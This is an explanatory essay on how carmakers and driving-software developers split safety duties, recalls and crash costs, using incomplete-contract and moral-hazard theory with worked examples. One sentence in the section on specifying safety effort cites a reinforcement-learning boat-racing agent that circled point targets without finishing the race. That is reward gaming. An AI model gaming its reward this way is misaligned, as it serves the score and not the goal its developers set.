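# Who bears safety responsibility when manufacturers and technology firms build AI together

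## How manufacturers and technology firms divide the work on a driving system

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for part of a journey, often using software that the company selling the car did not write. The manufacturer is the established company that builds the vehicle and sells it under its own name. The developer is the technology firm that writes or trains the driving software, alone or with the manufacturer. The two have to agree on who tests the software, who may change it once customers own the car, who keeps the data and who is responsible for any harm. If a car using the developer's software hits a stationary vehicle in its lane, which firm should have prevented the crash, and which firm pays?

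The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, examined two fatal crashes of this kind from 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia. In both, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E was running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, when it hit a stationary vehicle at highway speed. In San Antonio, a Chevrolet in front of the Ford swerved out of the lane, leaving a stopped Honda directly ahead. The NTSB found no record that the driver or the system braked or steered before the impact, which killed the Honda's driver. The board named the Ford's driver as the probable cause, saying the driver was likely distracted by the navigation system and relied too much on the automation. But the NTSB (2026) also called for standard performance requirements for such systems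 and closer oversight of them.

Ford sells BlueCruise as its own system. If the same car also used a technology firm's software, one more company might have been able to prevent a crash.

### Levels of driving automation

Each firm's responsibility depends partly on how much of the driving the system takes over. SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, defines the usual scale for this in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

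| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and remains the driver |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task under stated conditions | Need not watch the road, but must take over on request |
| 4 | The same, and reaches a safe stop by itself if something fails | Nothing, while the conditions hold |
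| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

On SAE's scale, Level 2 is driver assistance, and Level 3 and above is automated driving. The level describes how the driver and the system divide the driving, so even a very capable system can be Level 2. MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Mercedes-Benz is bringing to selected Californian cities in December 2026, handles a trip from starting point to destination but is still driver assistance (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). The industry often labels such systems "Level 2++", which is not on SAE's scale.

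In China, 73.6% of new cars had Level 2 driver assistance or above in August 2026, according to the *Huawei Qiankun National Day Travel Report* (2026) from Gasgoo, a Chinese motor-industry news service. That was about 1.1 million cars, and roughly half of them could handle city streets as well as motorways.

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to see the stopped vehicle and brake, while at Level 3 and above, avoiding the crash is part of the automated system's job. A Level 2 car may also have automatic emergency braking, but SAE International does not count that as driving automation because it acts only momentarily. The emergency braking may well come from a different supplier than the steering software.

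### The parts of a driving system

A driving system senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and, in some cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser light. These sensors feed a computer in the car that runs a trained model, a program that engineers fit to large quantities of recorded driving instead of writing every rule by hand. The model detects the road users around the car, plans a path and sends commands to the brakes and steering. Some systems also use a detailed map. A Level 2 car also has driver monitoring, usually a camera that checks whether the human is looking at the road.

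A failure in the radar, the model or the driver monitoring can contribute to a crash with a stopped vehicle. The radar may discount the vehicle's echo because bridges and signs also stand still and constantly return echoes. The model may have been trained on too few examples of a stopped car that appears when the car in front swerves away. The driver monitoring may classify a driver as attentive while they are looking at the navigation screen.

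Parts that work well separately can also fail in combination. A car travelling at 110 km/h that slows by 7 metres per second every second needs about 67 metres to stop, not counting any delay before the brakes engage. If a heavier car, or one with poorer tyres, slows by only 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 93 metres. A model that reliably recognises a stopped vehicle at 80 metres therefore gives the first car enough room to stop but not the second, even though an engineer who examined the model and the brakes separately would find nothing wrong with either. Making separately developed parts work safely together in one vehicle is called integration, and it is the task most likely to be left out when two firms divide the work.

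Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Jeep and Maserati, is trying out one such combination. Walford (2026), in the October instalment of *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes prototypes of a Fiat 500e and a Maserati Grecale, both driven by a single model from the British developer Wayve on Stellantis's computer platform. The companies do not rewrite the code for each car, and Stellantis expects to spend less on validating each one. It may well do so, but someone still has to check each pairing of model and car, because a small Fiat and a Maserati SUV brake differently. Stellantis plans its first commercial Wayve system for North America in 2028.

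### Four forms of alliance

In a **supplied-component** arrangement, the manufacturer buys one part to its own specification and remains in charge of the rest. Arbe, which makes imaging radar, has won a production programme on the Level 3 platform of a large carmaker that Walford does not name. Developers also buy components. Vimal (2026) reports in *Waymo signs multiyear AMD deal for autonomous driving compute* that Waymo, the robotaxi company, has agreed a multiyear deal for computing hardware from the chipmaker AMD. The car industry has traditionally bought its parts this way. This arrangement is the easiest to police because a buyer can test a radar against its specification on a bench.

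In one arrangement, the manufacturer builds the car and the developer supplies the complete driving system. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, does this on the largest scale. By July 2026, more than 25 brands had its Qiankun driving system in 1.9 million vehicles, according to Gasgoo's *Huawei's 6 Years in Autos* (2026). By 25 November, the system was in over 2 million vehicles, across 26 brands and 62 models, according to *华为靳玉志：乾崑已搭载26个品牌62款车型* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix).

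Reports of what Huawei charges differ somewhat. Gasgoo cites industry analysis that estimates 15,000 to 30,000 yuan per car for hardware and several thousand yuan a year for the software licence, plus 10 to 15% of sales. Yicai Global's *Chinese Carmaker Seres to Take Over Control of EV Brand Aito* (2026) reports that Seres, the manufacturer behind Aito, pays 2% of the retail price for the technology licence and 8% for selling through Huawei's channels, and buys hardware on top. On a car that costs 300,000 yuan (about $45,000), the two fees total 30,000 yuan before hardware. Seres paid Huawei 56.1 billion yuan in 2025, about a third of Seres's revenue, and made a loss in the first half of 2026. A manufacturer in that position may not be able to afford many engineers to check its supplier's work.

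Some carmakers have bought stakes in their supplier. Huawei moved its car business into a separate company, Yinwang, in January 2024 and kept the majority. That August, the electric car brand Avatr agreed to pay 11.5 billion yuan for 10% of Yinwang, and Seres bought another 10% for the same price. Avatr's stake earns it a share of the profit on every system Yinwang sells, including those sold to Avatr's competitors, but does not give it control of the software. In August 2026, an Avatr executive caused controversy with remarks that seemed to question the need for Huawei. Avatr clarified that Yinwang did not need to build a version of the driving system for Avatr alone, which suggests that the system has largely become a common product. An analyst quoted by Gasgoo adds that each carmaker still tunes the common system differently. Even a "complete" system therefore leaves some safety-relevant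 choices to the manufacturer.

The best-known objection to this form of alliance came from SAIC, one of China's large state-owned carmakers. Its chairman, Chen Hong, told the 2021 shareholder meeting that SAIC would not work with a firm like Huawei on automated driving (Monika, 2021, *SAIC Motor's chairman says SAIC unwilling to cooperate with Huawei*). He argued that if an outside supplier provided the complete system, the supplier would become the soul of the car and SAIC the body. *SAIC chairman rules out using Huawei's self-driving technology* (CnEVPost, 2021) quotes him as saying, "We want to take the soul into our own hands".

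Chen was talking about commercial independence, but the point also applies to safety, because a company that cannot inspect the software that steers its cars will struggle to find a fault in it. Jin Yuzhi, who runs Yinwang, calls Huawei an "electronic screw", meaning a small standard part. This understates Huawei's role, because its software controls when a car brakes.

SAIC held out for less than four years. The Shanghai government's *SAIC Motor, Huawei team up to advance smart electric vehicles* (2025) reports that it signed a comprehensive cooperation agreement with Huawei in February 2025. Shine's *SAIC unveils ambitious growth strategies at Auto Shanghai 2025* (2025) describes their joint brand, Shangjie, as covering vehicle design, driving technology, manufacturing, sales and service.

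Seres, by contrast, took over product definition, design, marketing, retail and service for Aito in mid-September 2026, while Huawei continued to supply the technology. The companies assured owners that over-the-air software updates would continue as before, according to Zhang (2026) in *Huawei, Seres reported to adjust EV collaboration model, sparking heated market discussion*. Seres had built its millionth Aito in January, so many cars were already on the road when the division of work changed.

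In November, Yinwang launched Xingchi, a second brand for Level 2 systems in cheaper cars. According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Launches New Assisted Driving Brand, Targeting China's Key Mid-Priced Car Market* (2026), Xingchi shares Qiankun's data and cloud computing, and Yinwang promises the same safety algorithms. A flaw in those algorithms could therefore be present in dozens of manufacturers' models.

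In joint development, engineers from both firms work on the system. Motional, a developer backed by Hyundai Motor Group, developed its robotaxi with Hyundai, basing it on the IONIQ 5 electric car. Walford (2026) reports in the December instalment of *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Motional and the ride-hailing company Uber began carrying passengers in the robotaxi without a driver in Las Vegas on 2 December 2026. Before the service began, an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, examined the robotaxi against an industry guideline for safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

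Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker Nvidia expanded their joint work on driver assistance and automated driving in October, according to *Mercedes-Benz expands automated driving alliance with Nvidia* (Vimal, 2026). The US developer Aurora works with truck makers, and Volkswagen's software company Cariad ended its partnership with the supplier Bosch in July after the two had finished a Level 2 system, according to *Cariad and Bosch end autonomous driving software partnership* (Vimal, 2026). Joint development combines knowledge of the vehicle and of the software, but it also makes it harder to establish afterwards which company decided how a given piece of code was written.

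Some developers buy vehicles from a manufacturer, add the sensors, computer and software, and run the fleet themselves. Waymo works like this. Its latest partner is Toyota, and the companies plan to start scaling up a fleet of automated Toyota bZ4X cars in Japan in 2027 (Leggett, 2026, *Toyota and Waymo advance autonomous driving collaboration*). When the two announced their plans, Waymo (2025) discussed both adding Toyota's vehicles to its own ride-hailing fleet and bringing its technology to Toyota's customers. The second idea would make Waymo more like Huawei, a developer whose system is in cars that other people own.

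Some alliances combine several forms of partnership or involve more than two firms. In a South Korean project that Walford reported in October, KG Mobility builds the cars, and a start-up, RideFlux, writes the driving program. The supplier Hyundai Mobis provides the computer and the software layer beneath that program, and will also help with integration. If one of these cars reacted late to a stopped vehicle, the cause could lie in any of the three companies' work.

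### Three kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" runs together several duties that need not belong to the same firm.

One kind of safety responsibility is the engineering duty to prevent harm by finding hazards, designing against them, testing the result and repairing what goes wrong. This duty makes sense only for a firm that has the information and the means to act.

Another duty is to regulators, and includes showing that a vehicle meets the rules, reporting crashes and running recalls to fix safety defects in vehicles already on the road. This duty can fall on the developer. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways after some had driven into closed lanes and construction zones. Walford reports that Waymo suspended highway driving in all 15 of its US markets and recalled more than 4,400 vehicles with a software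 update. The department dealt with Waymo, which does not manufacture cars but runs the fleet and controls the software.

The last duty is to pay, which covers compensating the injured person and then, often years later, settling how the two firms divide the cost.

The duties to fix a fault, recall the car and compensate victims can fall on different firms. Suppose a manufacturer sells a Level 2 car with a developer's software. After an update, the model starts to mistake stopped lorries for roadside structures, and a car hits one. Only the developer can inspect and retrain the model, so in practice the engineering duty is the developer's. The manufacturer's name is on the car's approval papers, so the regulator expects the manufacturer to carry out the recall. The victim's family also sues the manufacturer, and a court awards them $2 million. The contract includes an indemnity, which requires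 the developer to repay the manufacturer for specified losses, but only up to $500,000. The manufacturer has to cover the remaining $1.5 million, although it could not inspect the model or fix the fault.

Suppose instead that the model had recognised the lorry at 80 metres, as its specification required, but the car needed 93 metres to stop. The manufacturer would still face the recall and the lawsuit. The engineering duty would belong to whichever firm had agreed to check that the model recognised obstacles far enough away for the car to brake in time, though quite possibly neither firm had agreed to do so.

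## Why a contract cannot assign every safety duty in advance

The firms in the last example could have closed the gap with one clause requiring the driving model to recognise a stopped vehicle at 93 metres in the heavier car. But they would have had to foresee the need for it, and they would have needed similar clauses for wet roads, worn tyres, trailers, dirty cameras and every later update. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what each party must do in every situation. Almost every contract between firms is incomplete, and since the 1980s economists have studied how the gaps affect what each side is willing to spend.

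*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives three reasons why contracts have gaps. A court may be unable to check whether a situation occurred. The parties may not foresee the situation, or may be unable to describe it in advance. They may also foresee it but find it too costly to write down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) adds that a party sometimes deliberately avoids raising a problem because doing so would reveal private information. For example, a developer that knows its model performs poorly in low sun has little reason to propose a clause about those conditions.

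### Who decides when the contract has no answer

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) give the example of a publisher that orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. If the publisher then wants a second print run, which the contract does not cover, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. This is a residual control right, the right to make decisions about an asset that the contract does not cover. They define ownership as holding such rights.

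Another of their examples is closer to a car. A power station beside a coal mine has a boiler that works badly on impure coal. Coal may contain too many impurities to list in a contract, but once the problem turns out to be ash, both sides can see it and describe it. Which side then has to adapt depends on who owns the other. If the power station owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig where the coal is cleaner, and if the mine owns the power station, it can have engineers modify the boiler to burn coal with more ash.

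Alliances that build driving systems face the same choice. If a driving model reacts too late to stopped vehicles in a heavy car, the developer could retrain it, or the manufacturer could fit better brakes or limit the system to lower speeds. A contract could settle this question in advance. But Grossman and Hart point out that many such decisions may matter, each in a different situation, so it is cheaper to give one party every right the contract does not mention.

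Ownership here means control, not a share of the profits. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, note that a firm can always acquire part of another firm's profits by contract, and needs ownership only if it wants control. Avatr's stake in Yinwang gives it a share of profits without control. Even legal title may bring little control. Grossman and Hart observe that a client who buys a one-lawyer firm may be no better able than before to get a special service from that lawyer. A manufacturer that bought a driving model but could not hire the engineers who know how to retrain it would be in much the same position.

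### Why safety effort is hard to specify and to prove

A buyer can describe a radar by its range and error rate, but a learned driving model has no such short description. The contract can list test scenes instead, but the model may pass all of them and fail in one that nobody listed. Retraining the model to fix one failure can also change how it behaves elsewhere, so earlier test results may no longer hold.

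Engineers' training target has gaps too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare contracts with reward functions, the scores that some AI systems learn to maximise. In one boat-racing game, OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. Their paper is not about driving, but it suggests that an alliance's contract does not fully describe what the developer must do, nor does its training target fully describe how the car should drive.

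The firms could agree on results and leave the methods open. For example, a developer might promise at most one serious failure per 100 million kilometres. To be 95% confident in that promise, the manufacturer would need about 300 million kilometres without a serious failure, because a fleet with exactly the promised failure rate would still have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Strictly speaking, an update restarts the count.

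Effort is even harder to prove than results. The most important questions are how hard the developer's engineers searched for rare failures and how carefully the manufacturer checked the software in each car. After a crash, a court can examine the car's recordings, but these contain little evidence of which tests the companies did not run. Crash history is also an unreliable measure of care, because a careless developer can go years without a serious crash and a careful one can be unlucky.

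Firms can still contract on things that leave a record, such as the number of test kilometres, the storage of driving logs or a deadline for reporting crashes. Grossman and Hart assume for simplicity that a contract cannot cover any of the later decisions, but admit that this assumption is too strong for real firms.

### How hold-up discourages safety work

In Grossman and Hart's theory, gaps in a contract do harm when each firm decides how much to invest in the partnership, before the two firms bargain over how to fill them. Once a problem is clear, the firms bargain at no cost and always agree on the best available decision. But by then each firm has already spent its money, and the other can use this to extract better terms. Economists call this hold-up.

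Grossman and Hart assume that each firm ends up with what it would have earned if the talks had failed, plus half of what the two gain by agreeing. In their model the talks never fail, but the possibility of failure affects the price and therefore how much each firm invests beforehand.

Suppose the developer can spend $6 million teaching the driving model to react sooner to stopped vehicles. The fix is worth $10 million to the alliance, but the contract does not mention it, so the firms would have to negotiate how to split that value after the developer has done the work. If the manufacturer owns the model, the developer cannot use the fix elsewhere, and the manufacturer cannot install it without the developer's engineers. Neither firm gets anything from the fix if the talks fail, so they would split the $10 million equally. The developer expects to receive $5 million for work that would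 cost it $6 million, so it does not do the work.

If the developer owns the model, it can sell the same fix to other manufacturers for $8 million. An agreement with its partner adds only $2 million, of which the developer gets half. The developer therefore receives $9 million and makes a profit of $3 million, so this time it does the work.

The manufacturer also has its own safety work. Suppose matching the model's braking commands to each car's brakes and tyres costs it $6 million and is also worth $10 million. If the developer owns the model, the manufacturer needs the developer's consent to use this work. It would get $5 million, so it would not invest. If the manufacturer owns the model, it can use the same work in cars outside the alliance, where the work is worth $8 million. It would then get $9 million, so it would invest.

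| Who controls the driving model | Developer's $6 million fix | Manufacturer's $6 million fix | Combined net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Not made | Made | $4 million |
| Developer | Made | Not made | $4 million |
| Both, each with a veto | Not made | Not made | $0 |
| A complete contract requires both fixes | Made | Made | $8 million |

Transferring the model from one firm to the other only changes whose work is lost. If the developer's fix were worth $11 million and the manufacturer's still $10 million, the developer should own the model, because the alliance would then gain $5 million instead of $4 million. Grossman and Hart conclude more generally that control should go to the firm whose investment matters more, and that if both matter, it may be best for each firm to keep its own assets. They also find that a firm that controls everything may invest too much, because its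 strong bargaining position lets it keep so much of the return.

In this example, giving both firms a veto is the worst arrangement, because neither can take its work elsewhere. Hart and Moore conclude that no more than one party should be able to veto the use of an asset. But they assume that an investment improves people's skills rather than the asset itself. Retraining improves the driving model, and a manufacturer that owned the model might be able to use the improvement without the developer's engineers. The developer would then get nothing for its work, while a veto would have secured it half of the value. Joint control may therefore suit driving software better than Hart and Moore's main result suggests.

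The safety work most at risk in this example is repairs worth between $6 million and $12 million. A firm without control receives only half of a repair's value, so it will still spend $6 million on a repair worth more than $12 million, but it will neglect one worth less.

A safety fix has to be worth more before one firm will pay for it alone if three firms, rather than two, can block it. In an example from Hart and Moore, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a tycoon, the only customer on a yacht, values at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon and gets a third of the 240. That is only 80, so the chef does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can do without this particular skipper and gets half, or 120, which covers the cost. In an alliance like the South Korean one between KG Mobility, RideFlux and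 Hyundai Mobis, if each company could block a $6 million fix, the fix would have to be worth $18 million before any of them would pay for it alone.

Hart and Moore also conclude that if nobody can use an asset productively without a particular party, that party should own it, even if it invests little itself. They add that if two assets are useless apart, one party should own both, because otherwise each owner could withhold its asset to demand better terms from the other. A driving model and the data needed to retrain it come close to such a pair.

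Some evidence supports the theory, though it comes from other industries. In insurance, the important asset is the customer list. Grossman and Hart predicted that agents would own the list where renewals depend heavily on the agents' effort, and that insurers would own it elsewhere. Agents' effort matters more in car and property insurance, where customers renew often and can easily switch, than in life insurance, where many policies run for decades. Agents who owned their lists brought in about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance, but only about 12% in life insurance. In *Grossman–Hart (1986) Goes Global*, Antràs reviews evidence from international trade and calls it suggestive.

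### Sharing the cost of crashes

In the ownership example, both firms can see the fix and agree on what it is worth. But a manufacturer may not know how thoroughly the developer looked for rare failures, and the developer may not know how well the manufacturer keeps its sensors calibrated. When a firm bears only part of the loss from its carelessness and its partner cannot observe its effort, it tends to take too little care. Economists call this moral hazard, or double moral hazard when it affects both sides.

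*Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) studies the problem in sales of ordinary products, whose performance depends on both the seller and the buyer. In *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties* (Cooper and Ross, 1988), the buyer cannot readily see how much quality the seller built in, and the seller cannot see how carefully the buyer uses the product. The best warranty is partial, because a full warranty would give the buyer too little reason to take care, and no warranty would give the seller too little reason to build the product well. In an alliance, the manufacturer is the buyer of the driving software.

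Suppose, for example, that the manufacturer puts in safety effort *a* and the developer puts in *b*. Together they avoid crash losses of 10*a* + 20*b*, so a unit of the developer's effort prevents twice as much in losses as a unit of the manufacturer's. The efforts cost *a*²/2 and *b*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before.

If a single company made both decisions, it would raise each effort until one more unit cost as much as it saved. The next unit of manufacturer effort costs *a* and saves 10, so the company would choose *a* = 10. The next unit of developer effort costs *b* and saves 20, so it would choose *b* = 20. These efforts avoid losses of 100 + 400 = 500 and cost 50 + 200 = 250, for a net gain of 250.

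Now suppose the two firms are separate and the manufacturer bears all the losses. The manufacturer still chooses *a* = 10, but the developer chooses *b* = 0 because its own effort would save it nothing. The manufacturer's effort avoids losses of 100 at a cost of 50, so the net gain is only 50.

If the manufacturer bears a share *s* of the losses and the developer bears the rest, each firm counts only its own part of the saving. The manufacturer chooses *a* = 10*s* and the developer chooses *b* = 20(1 − *s*). Putting these into the formulas for losses and costs gives a net gain of

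250 − 50(1 − *s*)² − 200*s*².

The alliance loses 50(1 − *s*)² because the manufacturer does too little and 200*s*² because the developer does too little. The total loss is smallest when 100(1 − *s*) = 400*s*, which gives *s* = 0.2. The two losses are then 32 and 8, and the net gain is 210.

| Manufacturer's share | Developer's share | *a* | *b* | Losses avoided | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
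| 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 50% | 5 | 10 | 250 | 62.5 | 187.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 2 | 16 | 340 | 130 | 210 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 20 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 20 | 500 | 250 | 250 |

No split that adds up to 100% can reach 250, because both 50(1 − *s*)² and 200*s*² would have to be zero, and the manufacturer's share would then have to be 100% and 0% at the same time. In the last row of the table, each firm pays the whole loss, so together they pay twice the loss.

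Which firm bears most of the loss matters far more than getting the split exactly right. Moving the whole loss from the manufacturer to the developer raises the net gain from 50 to 200, and finding the best split adds only 10 more. In the earlier capped-indemnity example, the manufacturer bore 75% of the award. If it bore that share in every crash, the formula would give a net gain of about 134.

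The example also assumes that the two firms together bear the whole loss. If drivers and victims bore half of it, the firms' best option would be to put their entire half on the developer, for a net gain of 150.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) shows that when nobody can tell who slacked, a team that shares exactly what it produces cannot get every member to work at the efficient level. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof. Suppose the team's output falls slightly. To deter everyone from slacking, the pay scheme has to cut each member's pay by at least what that member would have saved by slacking. At the efficient level of effort, that saving roughly equals the lost output, so in a team of two the pay cuts must total about twice the lost output. But if the members share exactly what they produce, their total pay can fall only by the lost output.

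The solution is to let money leave the team. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed sum if the team reaches the efficient output and nothing if it falls short. For crashes, each firm could pay the full loss, one to the victim and the other to the state. Both firms would then make the efficient effort.

Under this arrangement, the firms would save money by hiding a crash from the state or settling it privately. The third party may also create moral hazard if it is brought in to break the budget, according to a 1984 argument by Eswaran and Kotwal that 鵜野 (2024) reviews in *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organisation"). This danger is one reason not to let an insurer or consultant collect the second payment, since a public regulator would probably be less tempted by the money than a private company.

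Holmström's result also has exceptions. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that if the members dislike risk, some contracts that keep all the money in the team can produce the efficient effort. The one that works in the most cases is a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one when the outcome is bad. In an alliance of two, one firm would take the whole punishment, and either board seems unlikely to sign that. Cooper and Ross find that a warranty spread over two periods can reach the best possible outcome under certain conditions. An alliance could try something similar by having the developer bear a larger share of the losses just after an update and a smaller share later.

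An indemnity from the developer to the manufacturer works much like a warranty. Limiting it is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because the manufacturer should bear part of the loss. How large a part depends on the terms.

### Objections to the theory

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) questions whether unforeseen situations limit contracts at all. If the firms cannot describe a future fix but can assign probabilities to what it might be worth, they can write the contract in terms of money and fill in the technical details once they know them. The difficulty is getting both firms to report the fix's value truthfully.

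Maskin describes a procedure for this, which the $10 million fix can illustrate. The manufacturer states what the fix is worth to it, and the price rises by a dollar for every dollar of stated value. Suppose the manufacturer says $7 million to lower the price. The developer may challenge this figure, in which case the manufacturer pays a fine and must either buy the fix for $8 million or go without it. It would go without if the fix were worth only $7 million, but because the fix is worth $10 million, it buys, which shows that it understated the value. If a challenge fails, the developer pays a larger fine, so it has no reason to challenge an honest statement. The manufacturer therefore states the true value at the outset. The developer receives the full value of any improvement, apart from a fixed sum agreed in advance, so it is willing to spend the $6 million even though the contract did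 not describe the fix.

This is a serious objection to the claim that firms leave gaps only because they cannot describe the future. Tirole (1999) also sees a tension in the theory, which assumes that the parties are rational but that contracting is costly for them. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, respond with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. It relies on firms always being able to renegotiate. The fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the manufacturer could profit by making a valid challenge fail. But just before paying the outsider, both firms would rather split the money between themselves, so the fine no longer works as intended.

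Maskin proposes replacing the fine with a bet in which the challenger is equally likely to pay its partner a very large sum or to receive it. The partner gains nothing on average, but a challenger that dislikes risk wants to avoid the bet. In theory this works if the sum is large enough, but a start-up cannot pay an unlimited sum, and a large carmaker may not worry much about a moderate one.

The procedure also works only if both firms know what the fix is worth by the time they bargain. A manufacturer that cannot inspect the software may not know this. The firms would also need sensible probabilities for their future gains and losses. A firm that cannot list the ways a driving model might fail probably cannot estimate how likely a failure is to lead to a recall or a ban from freeways. Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect such forecasts from real people, and suggests that limited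 rationality might explain incomplete contracts better.

The objection is weaker against the results on shared losses. In Maskin's example, one party's effort raises the product's value and the other's lowers the cost of making it, so each contribution can be seen separately. In a crash, the contributions are mixed together, and chance also plays a part. Maskin accepts that when effort only changes the odds of an outcome, double moral hazard would ordinarily keep the parties from the best result even if they could describe every situation in advance. The objection therefore does not overturn the example in which no split reaches 250.

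Another objection is that firms keep many promises that no court enforces. Legal scholars such as Stewart Macaulay have described relational contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that people enforce these by ending valuable relationships or imposing social sanctions. Reputation can have a similar effect. Grossman and Hart note that an insurer that stays in the market longer than any one agent has a reason to choose good agents, because its advertising depends on their quality.

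Firms that expect to keep working together can sometimes rely on informal promises. Suppose the manufacturer owns the driving model and informally promises to pay the developer $8 million for every $6 million fix, which leaves each firm $2 million better off. Once a fix is ready, the manufacturer could break its promise and bargain the price down to $5 million, saving $3 million. But the developer would then stop making fixes, and the manufacturer would lose $2 million on every future one. If the manufacturer values a dollar from the next fix at *d* dollars today, those losses are worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) million dollars. They exceed the $3 million saving if *d* is above 0.6, so the manufacturer would then do better to keep its promise. Since *d* also reflects the chance that the partnership lasts until the next fix, the promise fails if the manufacturer sees more than a 40% chance that the partnership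 will end before then.

A developer like Huawei, with dozens of brands as customers, has even more to lose from a bad reputation. This is a strong reason not to expect hold-up everywhere. Reputation works less well for effort that the partner cannot see, because a manufacturer cannot punish a developer for skipping a search for rare failures if it never finds out. Grossman and Hart add that reputation helps firms whether they are separate or merged, so it does not obviously change who should own what.

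The theory also treats each firm as one person. Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, argues that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains only why individuals own assets. The engineers who would have to find a fault in a driving model do not receive half of what their employer wins in a negotiation. Their own pay, deadlines and managers may matter more than the contract between the two companies.

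### What the cases should show if the theory is right

If the ownership theory is right, then when the developer controls the driving model, the neglected safety work should mostly be the manufacturer's, such as matching the model to each car's brakes. When the manufacturer controls the model, the neglected work should mostly be inside it. If what gets neglected does not depend on who controls the model, the theory is wrong or unimportant for cars.

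The neglected repairs should also be of moderate value, because firms would probably still pay for a repair worth several times its cost, whoever owns the software. If an alliance left a cheap and very valuable repair undone, that would need a different explanation, such as poor management or a failure to notice the problem.

When the contract does not cover a question, the firm that controls the relevant asset should get its way, even if its partner has more to lose. The truck maker PACCAR and the developer Aurora are one test of this.

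A developer that bears little of the cost of crashes is likely to put less effort into preventing them, especially effort that its partner cannot observe. A better-drafted contract would probably reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Penalties imposed on both firms from outside the alliance would probably reduce it more.

Informal cooperation should weaken when a partnership is about to end or when the firms change their roles, as Seres and Huawei did. If firms keep making repairs promptly until a partnership ends, that would suggest that reputation matters more than hold-up.

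Finally, if gaps in the contract cause safety work to be neglected, alliances should leave more of it undone than companies that develop the whole system themselves. If those companies neglect the same tasks just as often, the contract is not the cause.

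## Who tests what, and who answers for the whole vehicle

Judging whether alliances neglect safety work more often than single companies do requires knowing what the work is and who normally does it. Carmakers mostly follow ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety, which covers harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. It applies to a vehicle's whole life, from the first hazard analysis to scrapping, but leaves firms free to decide who does what. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management* (Frese, Hatebur and colleagues, 2018) explains that the standard sets no method for splitting technical responsibilities because it has to suit many kinds of project. According to slides from Automotive SPIN (2021), an Italian engineers' network, even the hazard analysis could go to the supplier, and this freedom is unavoidable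 because safety depends on the whole system rather than any one part.

### From hazard analysis to safety case

When a manufacturer buys a driving system from a developer, they might divide the work like this:

| Step | Firm that leads | What it needs from the other firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Manufacturer | The model's known weaknesses |
| Requirements | Manufacturer for the car, developer for the model | Braking figures, and the model's limits |
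| Component tests | Developer for the model | Realistic conditions for the car in question |
| Integration tests | Manufacturer | Software, logs and engineers who can read them |
| Safety case | Manufacturer for the car, developer for the model | Evidence, and the assumptions behind it |
| Approval | Manufacturer | Documents for the authority |

A developer that buys cars and runs them itself, as Waymo does, leads more of these steps.

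In the hazard analysis, engineers score each hazard for how severe the injuries could be (S1 to S3), how often cars are in the situation (E1 to E4) and how hard it is for people to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The scores determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how strict the later work must be. In effect, engineers add the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality control is enough.

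Suppose a fault could stop a Level 2 car from braking for stationary traffic on a motorway. The firms score the hazard S3 and E4. If they expect most drivers to notice and brake in time, they might choose C2, for a total of 9 and ASIL C. If drivers often look away, C3 is more realistic and the level rises to ASIL D. How often drivers look away depends partly on the cameras that monitor them. The manufacturer may be responsible for those cameras, but if they work poorly, the developer's software may also have to meet the stricter level.

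The firms then turn the hazards into requirements for each part. In the earlier example, the driving model recognised a stopped vehicle at 80 metres, and the car with better brakes needed about 67 metres to stop from 110 km/h. Those figures left out the delay before the brakes engage. If half a second passes between recognition and full braking, the car travels another 15 metres and needs 82 metres to stop, so even the car with better brakes can't stop in time. Part of the delay comes from the developer's software and part from the manufacturer's brakes, so the requirements have to divide the half-second between the two firms.

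Separate tests of the model on recorded scenes and the brakes on a test track will probably not reveal this problem. The missing 2 metres show up only when someone runs the model in the actual car and measures the whole sequence.

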